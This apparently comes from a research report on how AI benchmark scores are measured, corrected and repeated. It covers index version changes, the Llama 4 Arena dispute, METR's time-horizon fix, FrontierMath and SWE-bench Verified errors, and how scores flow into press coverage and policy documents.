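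One explanation is that version 5 is the better test. It raised the weight of private tests from 45% to 60%, which leaves less room for contamination. Open models seem to be weaker on questions their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open ones are 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. Earlier, when the index showed open models unusually close to the frontier, Interconnects also suspected that it was unrepresentative.

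Kimi's scores on the two coding tests fit this explanation. It led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the best open-weight model, which was not Kimi, scored 28%, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5.

But private questions can't account for most of the gap. Kimi was furthest behind the leaders on two tests that aren't private, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Opus 5.5 led it by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%. Together, those leads contribute 6.9 of the 12 points between the models. On AA-Briefcase, which is private, Kimi did better than Google's newest model.

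The two public tests are recent additions to the index, so developers may have had less time to train for them. Kimi may also be weaker at science. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese laboratories and said they had not made mathematics and science a priority. If so, Kimi fell largely because the index now tested more of its weak areas.

The other explanation is that the index doesn't measure models consistently from one version to the next. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied on version 4.3 and seven points apart on version 5, and private questions don't obviously explain that change. Kimi was two points ahead of Astra on 26 October and eleven points behind it a day later.

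Both explanations are partly right. The new version exposed a real weakness in Kimi, and its private questions make it more trustworthy for comparing models tested at the same time. But Kimi's rank depended heavily on which abilities Artificial Analysis chose to count, so a rank means little without the version of the index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi had overtaken Astra on the index, which was accurate when the article appeared but out of date within three days.

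Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### First place before public release

On 28 October, a day after version 5 came out, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Pearl reports that Google said in the second sentence of its announcement that the model ranked first on the new index, with 59 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) confirmed the score but noted that only selected users had access to the model. The score came from an independent evaluator, but most outsiders could not check it. Artificial Analysis could not yet rerun its tests through untraceable accounts either, because the model was not on public sale.

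Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point, and that lead depended on how the index's components were weighted. Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11%, against 50% for Opus 5.5. At a 5% weight, that difference gives Carbon an advantage of about two points. If Artificial Analysis had left out this component and spread its weight over the others, Opus 5.5 would probably have led by about a point. Including it is reasonable because users care about made-up answers, but a weight of 2% or 10% would also be reasonable.

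The lead was also too small to rule out chance. FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests together have only 308 tasks but carry half the weight. If the difficulty of the tasks is evenly spread, as in Miller's example, a leading model's total has a standard error of about 1.1 points, nearly all of it from those four tests, and that leaves out the uncertainty in AA-Briefcase. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, a lead of less than about two points could easily be chance. The firm's own interval is narrower, but it covers only the variation between reruns.

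By 17 November, Carbon was no longer first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It also listed Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, each a point higher than in October, so an existing model's score can change within weeks.

### Rankings by vote and the case of Llama 4

Arena converts its users' votes on pairs of answers into ratings on an Elo-like scale. The chance that model A beats model B is

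P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. With equal ratings, each wins half the time. A lead of 20 points means winning 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. Models several places apart can therefore be almost equally popular.

The best-known dispute about these ratings began in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the site, then called LMArena. But a note in the announcement disclosed that the rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

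LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and promised to tighten its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied rumours that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. He said the uneven quality people saw came from services that had not yet finished setting up the models.

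Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), who quote the interview in *The Benchmark Trap*, call this an admission of manipulation. But his statement doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the questions.

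Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one company. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many versions this way and publish only the best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiments, training on even a limited amount of this data more than doubled a model's win rate on an AI-graded test that imitates the site's prompts.

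Picking the best of many variants inflates a rating, just as picking the best of several effort settings does. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that every developer was free to submit models for testing, so submitting more of them gave no unfair advantage. It also said that a released model continues to collect new votes. Those votes largely deal with the problem of luck, because the extra 20 points would fade as they came in. They do less about the problem of data, since a company with the staff to test 27 variants learns much more about voters' tastes than one that tests a single model. LMArena rejected the paper's call to publish the scores of unreleased models, saying the public couldn't use them, but agreed to reconsider how often it showed each model to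 voters.

The site's policy, published in 2024 and kept after the dispute, limits its public leaderboard to models that outsiders can use through downloadable weights, an API or an online service. The experimental Maverick shows why the site needs to enforce this rule strictly. The policy also lets developers test unreleased models on the site under code names, so a developer can still try several versions and release the one that voters like best. This is legitimate as long as customers get the same version.

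## How are early figures corrected, and do the corrections catch up?

A published score can be wrong because somebody reported the wrong number, an evaluator analysed the results badly, or the benchmark itself contains mistakes. A wrong number is easy to replace, but a faulty benchmark is much harder to deal with because its mistakes affect the scores of every model tested on it.

### Wrong numbers

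Anthropic opens its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, with a dated list of changes. On 6 February it changed every mention of the computer-use test OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified. On 10 February it corrected a score on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, from 70.7% to 70.6%, and a week later it updated another score. The name change matters more than the 0.1-point correction because readers could otherwise have compared the model's score with those of rivals tested on a different version of OSWorld.

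Developers usually have to find such mistakes themselves, since only they have the records of the test runs. An outsider can at most notice that two of a developer's documents disagree. The correction also has to come from the developer. A dated list of changes lets people who copied the old figure discover that it has changed. OpenAI gave readers no such notice when it edited its Astra tables. Anthropic's card had a dated list, but an older copy of the card, whose list stops at 10 February, stayed online at another address, so anyone who followed a link to that copy would have missed the last correction.

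Sometimes the score is right and only the model's name needs correcting. ARC Prize, for example, kept its scores for OpenAI's December 2024 model but renamed the model "o3-preview".

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which it expects models to succeed half the time, are more exposed to mistakes in analysis, because METR has to infer them from a fitted curve. It has about 230 tasks, and for most of the longer ones it has only estimated how long a person would need. In the curve, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

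P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's corrected figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The model therefore has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

This curve is so flat that a small difference in success rate produces a large difference in time horizon. If Opus 4.6 completed 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its time horizon would be almost 17 hours.

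### The mistake METR fixed in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software applied a penalty that grew with β² when it fitted curves to the data. This is a form of regularisation, a common technique for discouraging extreme values, and it made every curve flatter than the data justified.

The penalty lengthened the time horizons of strong models. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length, so most of the data on a strong model came from tasks much shorter than its 50% time horizon. A flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the time horizon. METR reports in a note on the mistake that the fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less.

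METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so the uncorrected figure stood for 11 days. The website Aigazine copied that figure and its 95% interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for the corrected figure. The table compares the uncorrected and corrected figures with the results of other analyses METR tried.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
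|---|---|---|
| Original, with the penalty | about 14 h 30 min | 6 to 98 hours |
| Corrected, without the penalty | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Corrected, with the same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | – |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | – |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | – |

Only the penalty was a mistake. The last three rows reflect choices METR could reasonably have made, and each would have changed the estimate more than the correction did. The estimate drops when only private tasks are used, almost entirely because this leaves out a few public research-engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

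The fitted curve can also give a strictly better model a shorter time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, while a 20% cut would lower the estimate only to about 3 hours 50 minutes. A researcher who helped write the original time-horizon paper stressed in a post for METR that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The researcher also noted that METR averages people's times with a geometric mean and that an ordinary average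 would make them about 25% longer, so a routine choice of convention can matter as much as the mistake did.

The mistake was still worth fixing because it pushed the strongest models' estimates in the same direction, so testing more models would not have averaged it out. It made progress look slightly faster than it was. Newsroom America reports that time horizons double every four months, attributing the figure to METR's original chart. At that pace, a 20% cut amounts to between five and six weeks of progress.

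METR had made a larger change in January 2026, when it replaced its set of tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), it dropped 15 of the 170 old tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The essay *METR Time Horizons* explains that the new tasks took people longer and that the discarded ones had flaws. METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The essay puts the recent pace on the new tasks at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Some of that difference probably reflects faster progress in recent models rather than the change in tasks.

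The new set did not last long either. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in its progress report that February, and Kinniment and colleagues presented another round of measurements in November.

Outsiders can look for mistakes in METR's analysis because METR publishes its code and the results of individual runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), for example, finds that human completion time is generally a strong predictor of how difficult a task is for AI, but a weak one for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. A jump in a model's time horizon within that range should therefore be interpreted differently from a jump elsewhere. Mistakes in the tasks are harder for outsiders to find because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private.

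### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are also mostly secret, so few people could have found its mistakes. Apart from Epoch AI and the mathematicians who had worked on the problems, only OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, could compare a model's answers with the official ones. Even OpenAI lacked some of the solutions. It had only 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

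On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right, but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. For the next month, readers had only the old scores, though they knew many of the problems were probably faulty.

Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, and the final count of errors was higher than the first:

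| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Errors on this scale probably hid how close the best models were to the highest score the test allowed. If every faulty problem in Tiers 1–3 caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% before the audit, which may have been most of the achievable score.

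On version 2, scores rose sharply while the ranking of models stayed similar. GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on Tier 4 (17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (30 of 41). The repairs alone can't quite explain that increase. Even if all 17 problems GPT-5.5 had solved survived the audit unchanged, and it then solved all 12 of the repaired ones, it would have reached only 29. At least one more success, and probably several, must have come from running the model again, either by chance or because some setting had changed.

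Epoch AI keeps the version 1 results on a separate page, so readers can still trace an old figure. But nobody can convert an old percentage into a new one without the model's answers to each problem, and those answers don't help where a problem's wording has changed, so somebody has to run the model again. For older models that developers no longer offer, the version 1 score may remain the only one.

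### Withdrawing SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems it had helped select in 2024, when three software engineers reviewed each problem to weed out unfair ones. OpenAI announced the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) and asked other developers to stop reporting scores too.

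OpenAI staff examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, although that name did not appear in the task description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

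OpenAI looked only at problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, roughly 3 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

The benchmark was also contaminated. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each reproduced the original programmers' fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. If it solved all of those from memory, contamination added about 6 points to its score.

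The two faults push scores in opposite directions, which helps explain why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Faulty tests can be rewritten, as Epoch AI did with faulty mathematics problems, but a developer can't easily remove memorized answers from a model. OpenAI also had less to lose than some rivals, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. However, OpenAI published transcripts for others to inspect, and these are as damaging to its own model as to the other two.

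But OpenAI could not stop others from using the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still lists results under the label "Flawed", next to the old estimate of a 5–10% error rate. Epoch AI had also upgraded its harness on 12 February, which raised scores significantly. A model could therefore have two quite different scores from Epoch AI, whose chart now shows only those from the new harness by default.

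### Wrong answers in MMLU

The older knowledge test MMLU shows how long such mistakes can last. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published on 1 December. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer but the official answer was different. The official answer was wrong in 63 cases, and the models were right in 61 of those. The other six cases remained unresolved.

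An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of these errors, so 29 were new. But unanimous disagreement exposed only 40% of the 85 answers that MMLU-Redux had corrected in the same set of questions. Together, the two studies identify 114 wrong answers, or about 2% of the questions. These errors matter when two models near the top are a point apart, but they are too few to affect most other comparisons.

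Anyone can audit MMLU because its questions and answers are public. But a correction published as a separate dataset doesn't change the original, which people can still download and use. Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows. The makers of MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options for existing MMLU questions. In one converted question, the answer key marked 198.7 metres as correct, although the right answer, 209.1 metres, was listed further down. JudgeBench, which tests how well AI models grade answers, then reused the question with the wrong answer, so fixing MMLU-Pro would not fix JudgeBench.

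Errors in a test's official answers usually affect scores more than rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the official answers to 612 medical questions, mostly ones on which the leading models disagreed or that all 12 tested models had missed. A second reviewer was told to defend the official answers, and 125 of the audit's objections held up. Leaving out those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order only by separating two DeepSeek models that had been tied. No clinicians have yet reviewed the objections, but the pattern matches FrontierMath's. A wrong official answer lowers the scores of all capable models by about the same amount. Contamination is more likely to change a ranking, because it favours whichever model has memorised the most test material.

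### Which version do later sources use?

Nobody keeps a record of copied scores, so it is hard to say how often a correction reaches the copies. A handful of later sources on two corrected results, Opus 4.6's time horizon and the FrontierMath scores, give only examples of what happens after a correction.

On 3 March, METR lowered its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. Cotra, who works at METR, was using the new figure by 5 March, and Epoch AI's database had it by 21 March. But on 2 April, Griffin (2026) still wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6 gets closer to automating an entire day* that the model could "reliably complete" tasks that take an expert nearly 15 hours. The word "reliably" is a bigger problem than the outdated number, because the estimate is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the corrected time horizon was only about 70 minutes.

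The software company MindStudio noticed the regularisation problem but got its direction wrong. It claims on its blog that the penalty made time horizons too short and that a curve with one fixed slope would raise them by about 35%. METR found that the penalty had made strong models' time horizons too long, and its fixed-slope result for Opus 4.6 was about 30% lower than the corrected figure. MindStudio cites an interview with David Rein, who helped write METR's original paper, so the confusion could have arisen in the interview or in MindStudio's account of it.

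Two research papers from October 2026 are more careful. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites time horizons for an older Claude model along with the month of METR's report and the version of the task set, so readers can check whether the figures are current. *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves every model with a time horizon above 16 hours out of its trend projection, in line with METR's warning that measurements in that range are unreliable.

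The FrontierMath correction seems to have spread more cleanly. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists version 2, which has 338 problems, and warns against comparing version 2 scores with earlier ones. OpenAI's September table for GPT-6 Astra evidently uses the new version too, because its Tier 4 scores fit a set of 41 problems, the 43 minus the two public ones.

Labelling may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI gave the corrected benchmark a new version number and moved the old results elsewhere. METR changed the figure for Opus 4.6 on 3 March but kept the measure's name, "Time Horizon 1.1". Its public log records the correction in one line, without the old or new values. Someone who had copied "14.5 hours, Time Horizon 1.1" could not tell from the label that the figure was out of date.

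Corrections are even harder to track when a benchmark is withdrawn. On 2 September 2026, more than six months after OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 80.9% SWE-bench, 30-Min Autonomy* (Cross, 2026) presented that score as a main reason to take notice of the model. The article copied the published score accurately. OpenAI had questioned what such scores mean but had not issued replacement scores, so a writer or database checking for an updated number would have found none.

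## How do unverified figures reach the press and policy documents?

A benchmark score often reaches an official indirectly. A developer or evaluator publishes it, journalists report it, a reference work collects it, and an adviser cites the reference work. Each writer tends to have less space to describe the test than the one before, so they gradually leave out the harness, the effort setting, the uncertainty and the name of whoever ran the test.

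One coding score is a convenient example because most of its path is public. The makers of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, compare models using the same simple harness. Willison welcomed this comparison because its scores did not come from the labs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8% at high reasoning effort.

That score appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The coding section gives the effort setting and a footnote explains the common harness, but the score has no error bar. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.9 points. The next three models were within 1.2 points of the leader, so chance could account for the order of the top four.

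In the overview of the same chapter, Stanford HAI presents coding results as a share of a human baseline. On that scale, performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. If the 76.8% is the raw score behind this, the human baseline must be near 80%. The Decoder then reported that performance on the benchmark had jumped "from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year", without saying what these were percentages of. The law firm Burges Salmon included the same rise in its summary of the index.

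| Step | What the reader learns | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's leaderboard | Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% at high effort, with a common harness, in a test by the benchmark's makers | – |
| Stanford HAI, section on coding | The same, with the harness in a footnote | Any sign of how uncertain the score is |
| Stanford HAI, overview | The best model is close to 100% of the human baseline | Model, raw score, harness, effort setting, who measured |
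| The Decoder | Performance is at nearly 100% | The human baseline |

A reader of the last version could easily conclude that AI had solved nearly the whole benchmark, even though nobody in this chain made up or miscopied a number. In the makers' own test, the best model still failed on almost a quarter of the benchmark.

Stories about a launch start from the developer's page, so it is especially important that they name who ran the tests. Chan cites a 2024 Ars Technica headline in which Claude 3 was "claimed to have 'near-human' abilities". The headline includes the word "claimed" but no test or score that a reader could look up.

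### What research on AI journalism has found

Developers used to establish what their models could do mainly in peer-reviewed papers. Baack and colleagues argue that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced those papers, for researchers as well as the public. Journalists covering a new model therefore usually start with a text from the company that sells it.

News coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims about AI's abilities at face value, Nielsen concluded in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2024 review of research written as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia.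 Researchers in Canada found that newspapers there treated AI more as business news than as science and seldom quoted critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found largely positive evaluations of the technology.

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* bases the British figures on eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. The figures are evidence about who sets the agenda. The 60% does not measure how many articles were uncritical, because an article about a product announcement can still be critical of it.

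João Magalhães and Rik Smit closely read articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also continuing coverage of struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens. The three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as undecided. Magalhães still criticised the coverage, saying that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists had served the interests of large technology companies and neglected people who wanted to resist it.

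A third study helps reconcile the two views. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including the benefits and costs it mentioned, its use of superlatives and the people it cited. The overall tone was cautious, and the articles dealt more with present uses than with grand predictions. But the tone was more positive when only the developers or vendors of an AI tool discussed it.

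That last finding matters most in the first days after a release, when the developer may be the only one reporting a model's scores. It is a correlation, and may arise because editors assign product news to less critical writers. But it fits both earlier results, since leading newspapers can be sceptical about AI in general and still repeat a company's account of a particular product, especially if nobody else has tested it.

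None of this research establishes how newspapers treat benchmark scores. Most of the data is from before ChatGPT or from its first year, and the studies examine tone, themes and sources, not whether an article names the harness or who ran the test. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a checklist based on more than 50 articles from major publications, includes uncritical repetition of PR statements. The checklist describes this mistake well but does not estimate how common it is.

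It takes only a few words to say who measured a score. EvalEval, whose website attributes each score to a document and an organisation, suggests in a guide that journalists state who reported a result and where, instead of just crediting "the company". Anyone who wants to check the score then knows where to start.

### Eight figures in official and widely used reports

Policymakers often get their figures from reports meant to sort the evidence for them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most authoritative. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It was written to give governments a shared account of what AI can do and what risks it poses, and it makes no policy recommendations.

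Nobody appears to have systematically audited how such documents cite capability figures. The table traces eight figures from the safety report, an article about an update to it, and the AI Index. These examples can't show how often a given problem occurs.

| Figure | Where it appears | Source it cites | Who ran the test | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents "reliably" complete some half-hour programming tasks | Safety report | METR's original time-horizon paper | METR | METR replaced its task set in January 2026 |
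| Over 80% on GPQA | Safety report | Apparently a company publication | Probably a developer | No known revision |
| FrontierMath, from about 10% to about 25% during 2025 | Article on the update | None in that sentence | Apparently Epoch AI | Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems |
| GPQA Diamond, 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 in late 2024 | AI Index | Epoch AI | OpenAI | OpenAI released a different version of o3 |
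| GPQA Diamond, 93% in 2025 | AI Index | Epoch AI | Probably Epoch AI | No known revision |
| SWE-bench Verified, 76.8% | AI Index | The benchmark's leaderboard | The benchmark's makers | OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 31.3% | AI Index | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems |
| OSWorld, 66.3% | AI Index | Epoch AI's database | Unclear from the citation | Developers now also use OSWorld 2.0 |

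The safety report marks its source for the GPQA score with an asterisk. The asterisk seems to indicate a publication by an AI company, since the source for Google's Gemini Robotics also has one and the source for Epoch AI's data does not. If so, readers can tell that the score comes from industry only if they notice a symbol inside a reference number.

The first row is a true figure without its conditions. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. According to the chapter on capabilities, the best systems succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks and 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours. Most people would not call a system that fails one time in five reliable, and an official who reads only the list will not see the 80% figure.

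The two-hour figure was also out of date when the safety report came out in February 2026. By the end of December, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at the same 50% success rate. A document that goes through several rounds of review by governments, companies and outside experts can hardly avoid this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

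### Where was the frontier in December 2024?

The third and fourth rows cover the same period but imply quite different scores for the leading models. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the article about the safety report's update, says that leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond had risen from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. Stanford HAI says that o3 scored 87.7% on the same test in late 2024.

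Both figures can be right. OpenAI did not put o3 on sale until April 2025, so an o3 score from late 2024 must come from the company's own demonstration that December. The 75% is presumably the best result among models that people could use at the time. GPQA scores rose by 10 points in less than a year if the starting point is the lower figure, but fell slightly if it is the higher one.

The same thing happens with FrontierMath. The Transformer article says the best score rose from about 10% at the beginning of 2025 to about 25%. The 10% matches Epoch AI's test of o3, but OpenAI had reported 25% for o3 in December 2024. Anyone who started from OpenAI's figure would find no progress during 2025.

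Epoch AI's figures are the better starting point for a trend, because a trend should be based on released models measured in roughly the same way. But the article gives only the percentages, not who measured them. A reader who compared them with the AI Index would find an unexplained contradiction.

The same Stanford HAI chapter warns that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own, and links to a news story about o3. But it quotes the 87.7% figure without saying that OpenAI measured it.

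The chapter also contains two scores for another model on the same test. A timeline of important releases lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% or higher on SWE-bench Verified, which appears to be Anthropic's own figure. The chart in the coding section shows 71.4%, measured with the benchmark makers' common harness. A reader who took Sonnet's score from the timeline and Opus 4.5's 76.8% from the chart would wrongly rank Sonnet above Opus.

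### When the cited source changes

Four rows of the table cite Epoch AI. Epoch AI also lists outside results, so readers can't always tell from its name in a caption who ran the test. For OSWorld, they would have to look up the individual score in the database.

The database also changes. The safety report charts scores on four benchmarks up to November 2025 and credits the data to Epoch AI. Since then, Epoch AI has retested key models on one of the four, SWE-bench Verified, with its upgraded harness, and has replaced another, FrontierMath, with the corrected version. Anyone who follows the citation now will therefore find numbers that differ from the chart, even though Bengio and colleagues copied the data correctly.

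The FrontierMath corrections also affect the AI Index's claims about the limits of AI. Stanford HAI wrote that the best models still failed on roughly two out of three problems in the hardest tier, which accurately described the 31.3% score. But some of those failures were probably correct answers that a faulty answer key marked as wrong.

The AI Index also contains plain mistakes, though most are small. The top score on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, is 50.1% in the chapter's highlights and 50.6% in the main text. GPT-5.2's score on Vibe Code Bench, a test of building whole web applications, is nearly 47% in the text and 53.5% in the chart. Perhaps someone updated the chart from a newer version of the leaderboard but not the text.

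A publisher can fix a mistake like this by changing the number. But the figures behind "close to 100%" and "reliably" are correct, so no erratum will ever appear. To fix those claims, the publisher and everyone who copied the sentence would have to restore the missing condition. In these two reports, missing conditions are much more misleading than wrong numbers.

Stanford HAI also lists Jack Clark of Anthropic on the AI Index's steering committee, which is a possible conflict of interest. This isn't evidence of bias, and the coding chart that ranks an Anthropic model first uses scores from the benchmark's makers. But the possible conflict is another reason to state next to each score who measured it.

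### Benchmarks in law

Some laws already give benchmarks an official role. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) list the relevant provisions of the European Union's AI Act in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*. They work at the European Commission's research centre but write in their own names.

| Provision of the AI Act | Role of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Article 15(2) | Helping to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure |
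| Article 51(1) and Annex XIII | Helping to decide which general-purpose models have "high-impact capabilities" and so pose a systemic risk |
| Article 58(2) | Development of benchmarks in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision |
| Articles 66(g) and 68(3) | Contributions to new benchmarks from the AI Board and a panel of scientists |

Article 51 bears most directly on the first weeks after a release. A model's classification affects its developer's obligations, so a high score can bring legal duties as well as commercial benefits. A developer might therefore want its model to look capable in the announcement but unremarkable in documents for the regulator. Eriksson and colleagues mention research on "sandbagging", in which a developer makes a model score lower on a test than it could.

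Early drafts of the EU's code of practice also named benchmarks among the best methods for assessing risk. In the United States, benchmarks played a part in an executive order on AI that the government has since revoked, and in rules on AI technology exports. Eriksson and colleagues expect them to matter for audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

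Their review covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, and groups the criticisms under nine headings, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. Because they searched for critical work, the review can't show what share of benchmarks are bad, but it does show that the criticisms come from many fields, including cybersecurity, linguistics and economics.

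It is harder to find out how often a benchmark score has changed a decision. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that officials and companies already base important decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on doubtful readings of benchmark results, but its summary gives no examples. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) says in passing that companies cite benchmark scores in regulatory filings, but does not count the filings. Both claims are plausible, but they do not show how large the problem is.

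The Stanford brief explains more specifically how officials can misread a correct score. Developers have cited results on GPQA, a science test, to support claims that a model can reason in general, so the brief proposes checking whether a claim matches what the test measured. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, worries that record scores will persuade governments that models are ready for politically sensitive work. Turobov asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge Britain's compensation scheme for people infected by contaminated blood. The model recommended sending the rules back for revision and concentrated on deadlines, budgets and administrative capacity, which Turobov considered far from sensible political judgement. No score on a science test could have predicted that answer, though one question to one model proves little.

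### South Korea's foundation-model competition

South Korea's government runs a competition to develop national foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. In the second round, it used a private ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as part of its evaluation. 서 reports that Motif 3, from the company Motif Technologies, had the highest index score of all the entrants, 47 points. The government still eliminated it on the overall assessment.

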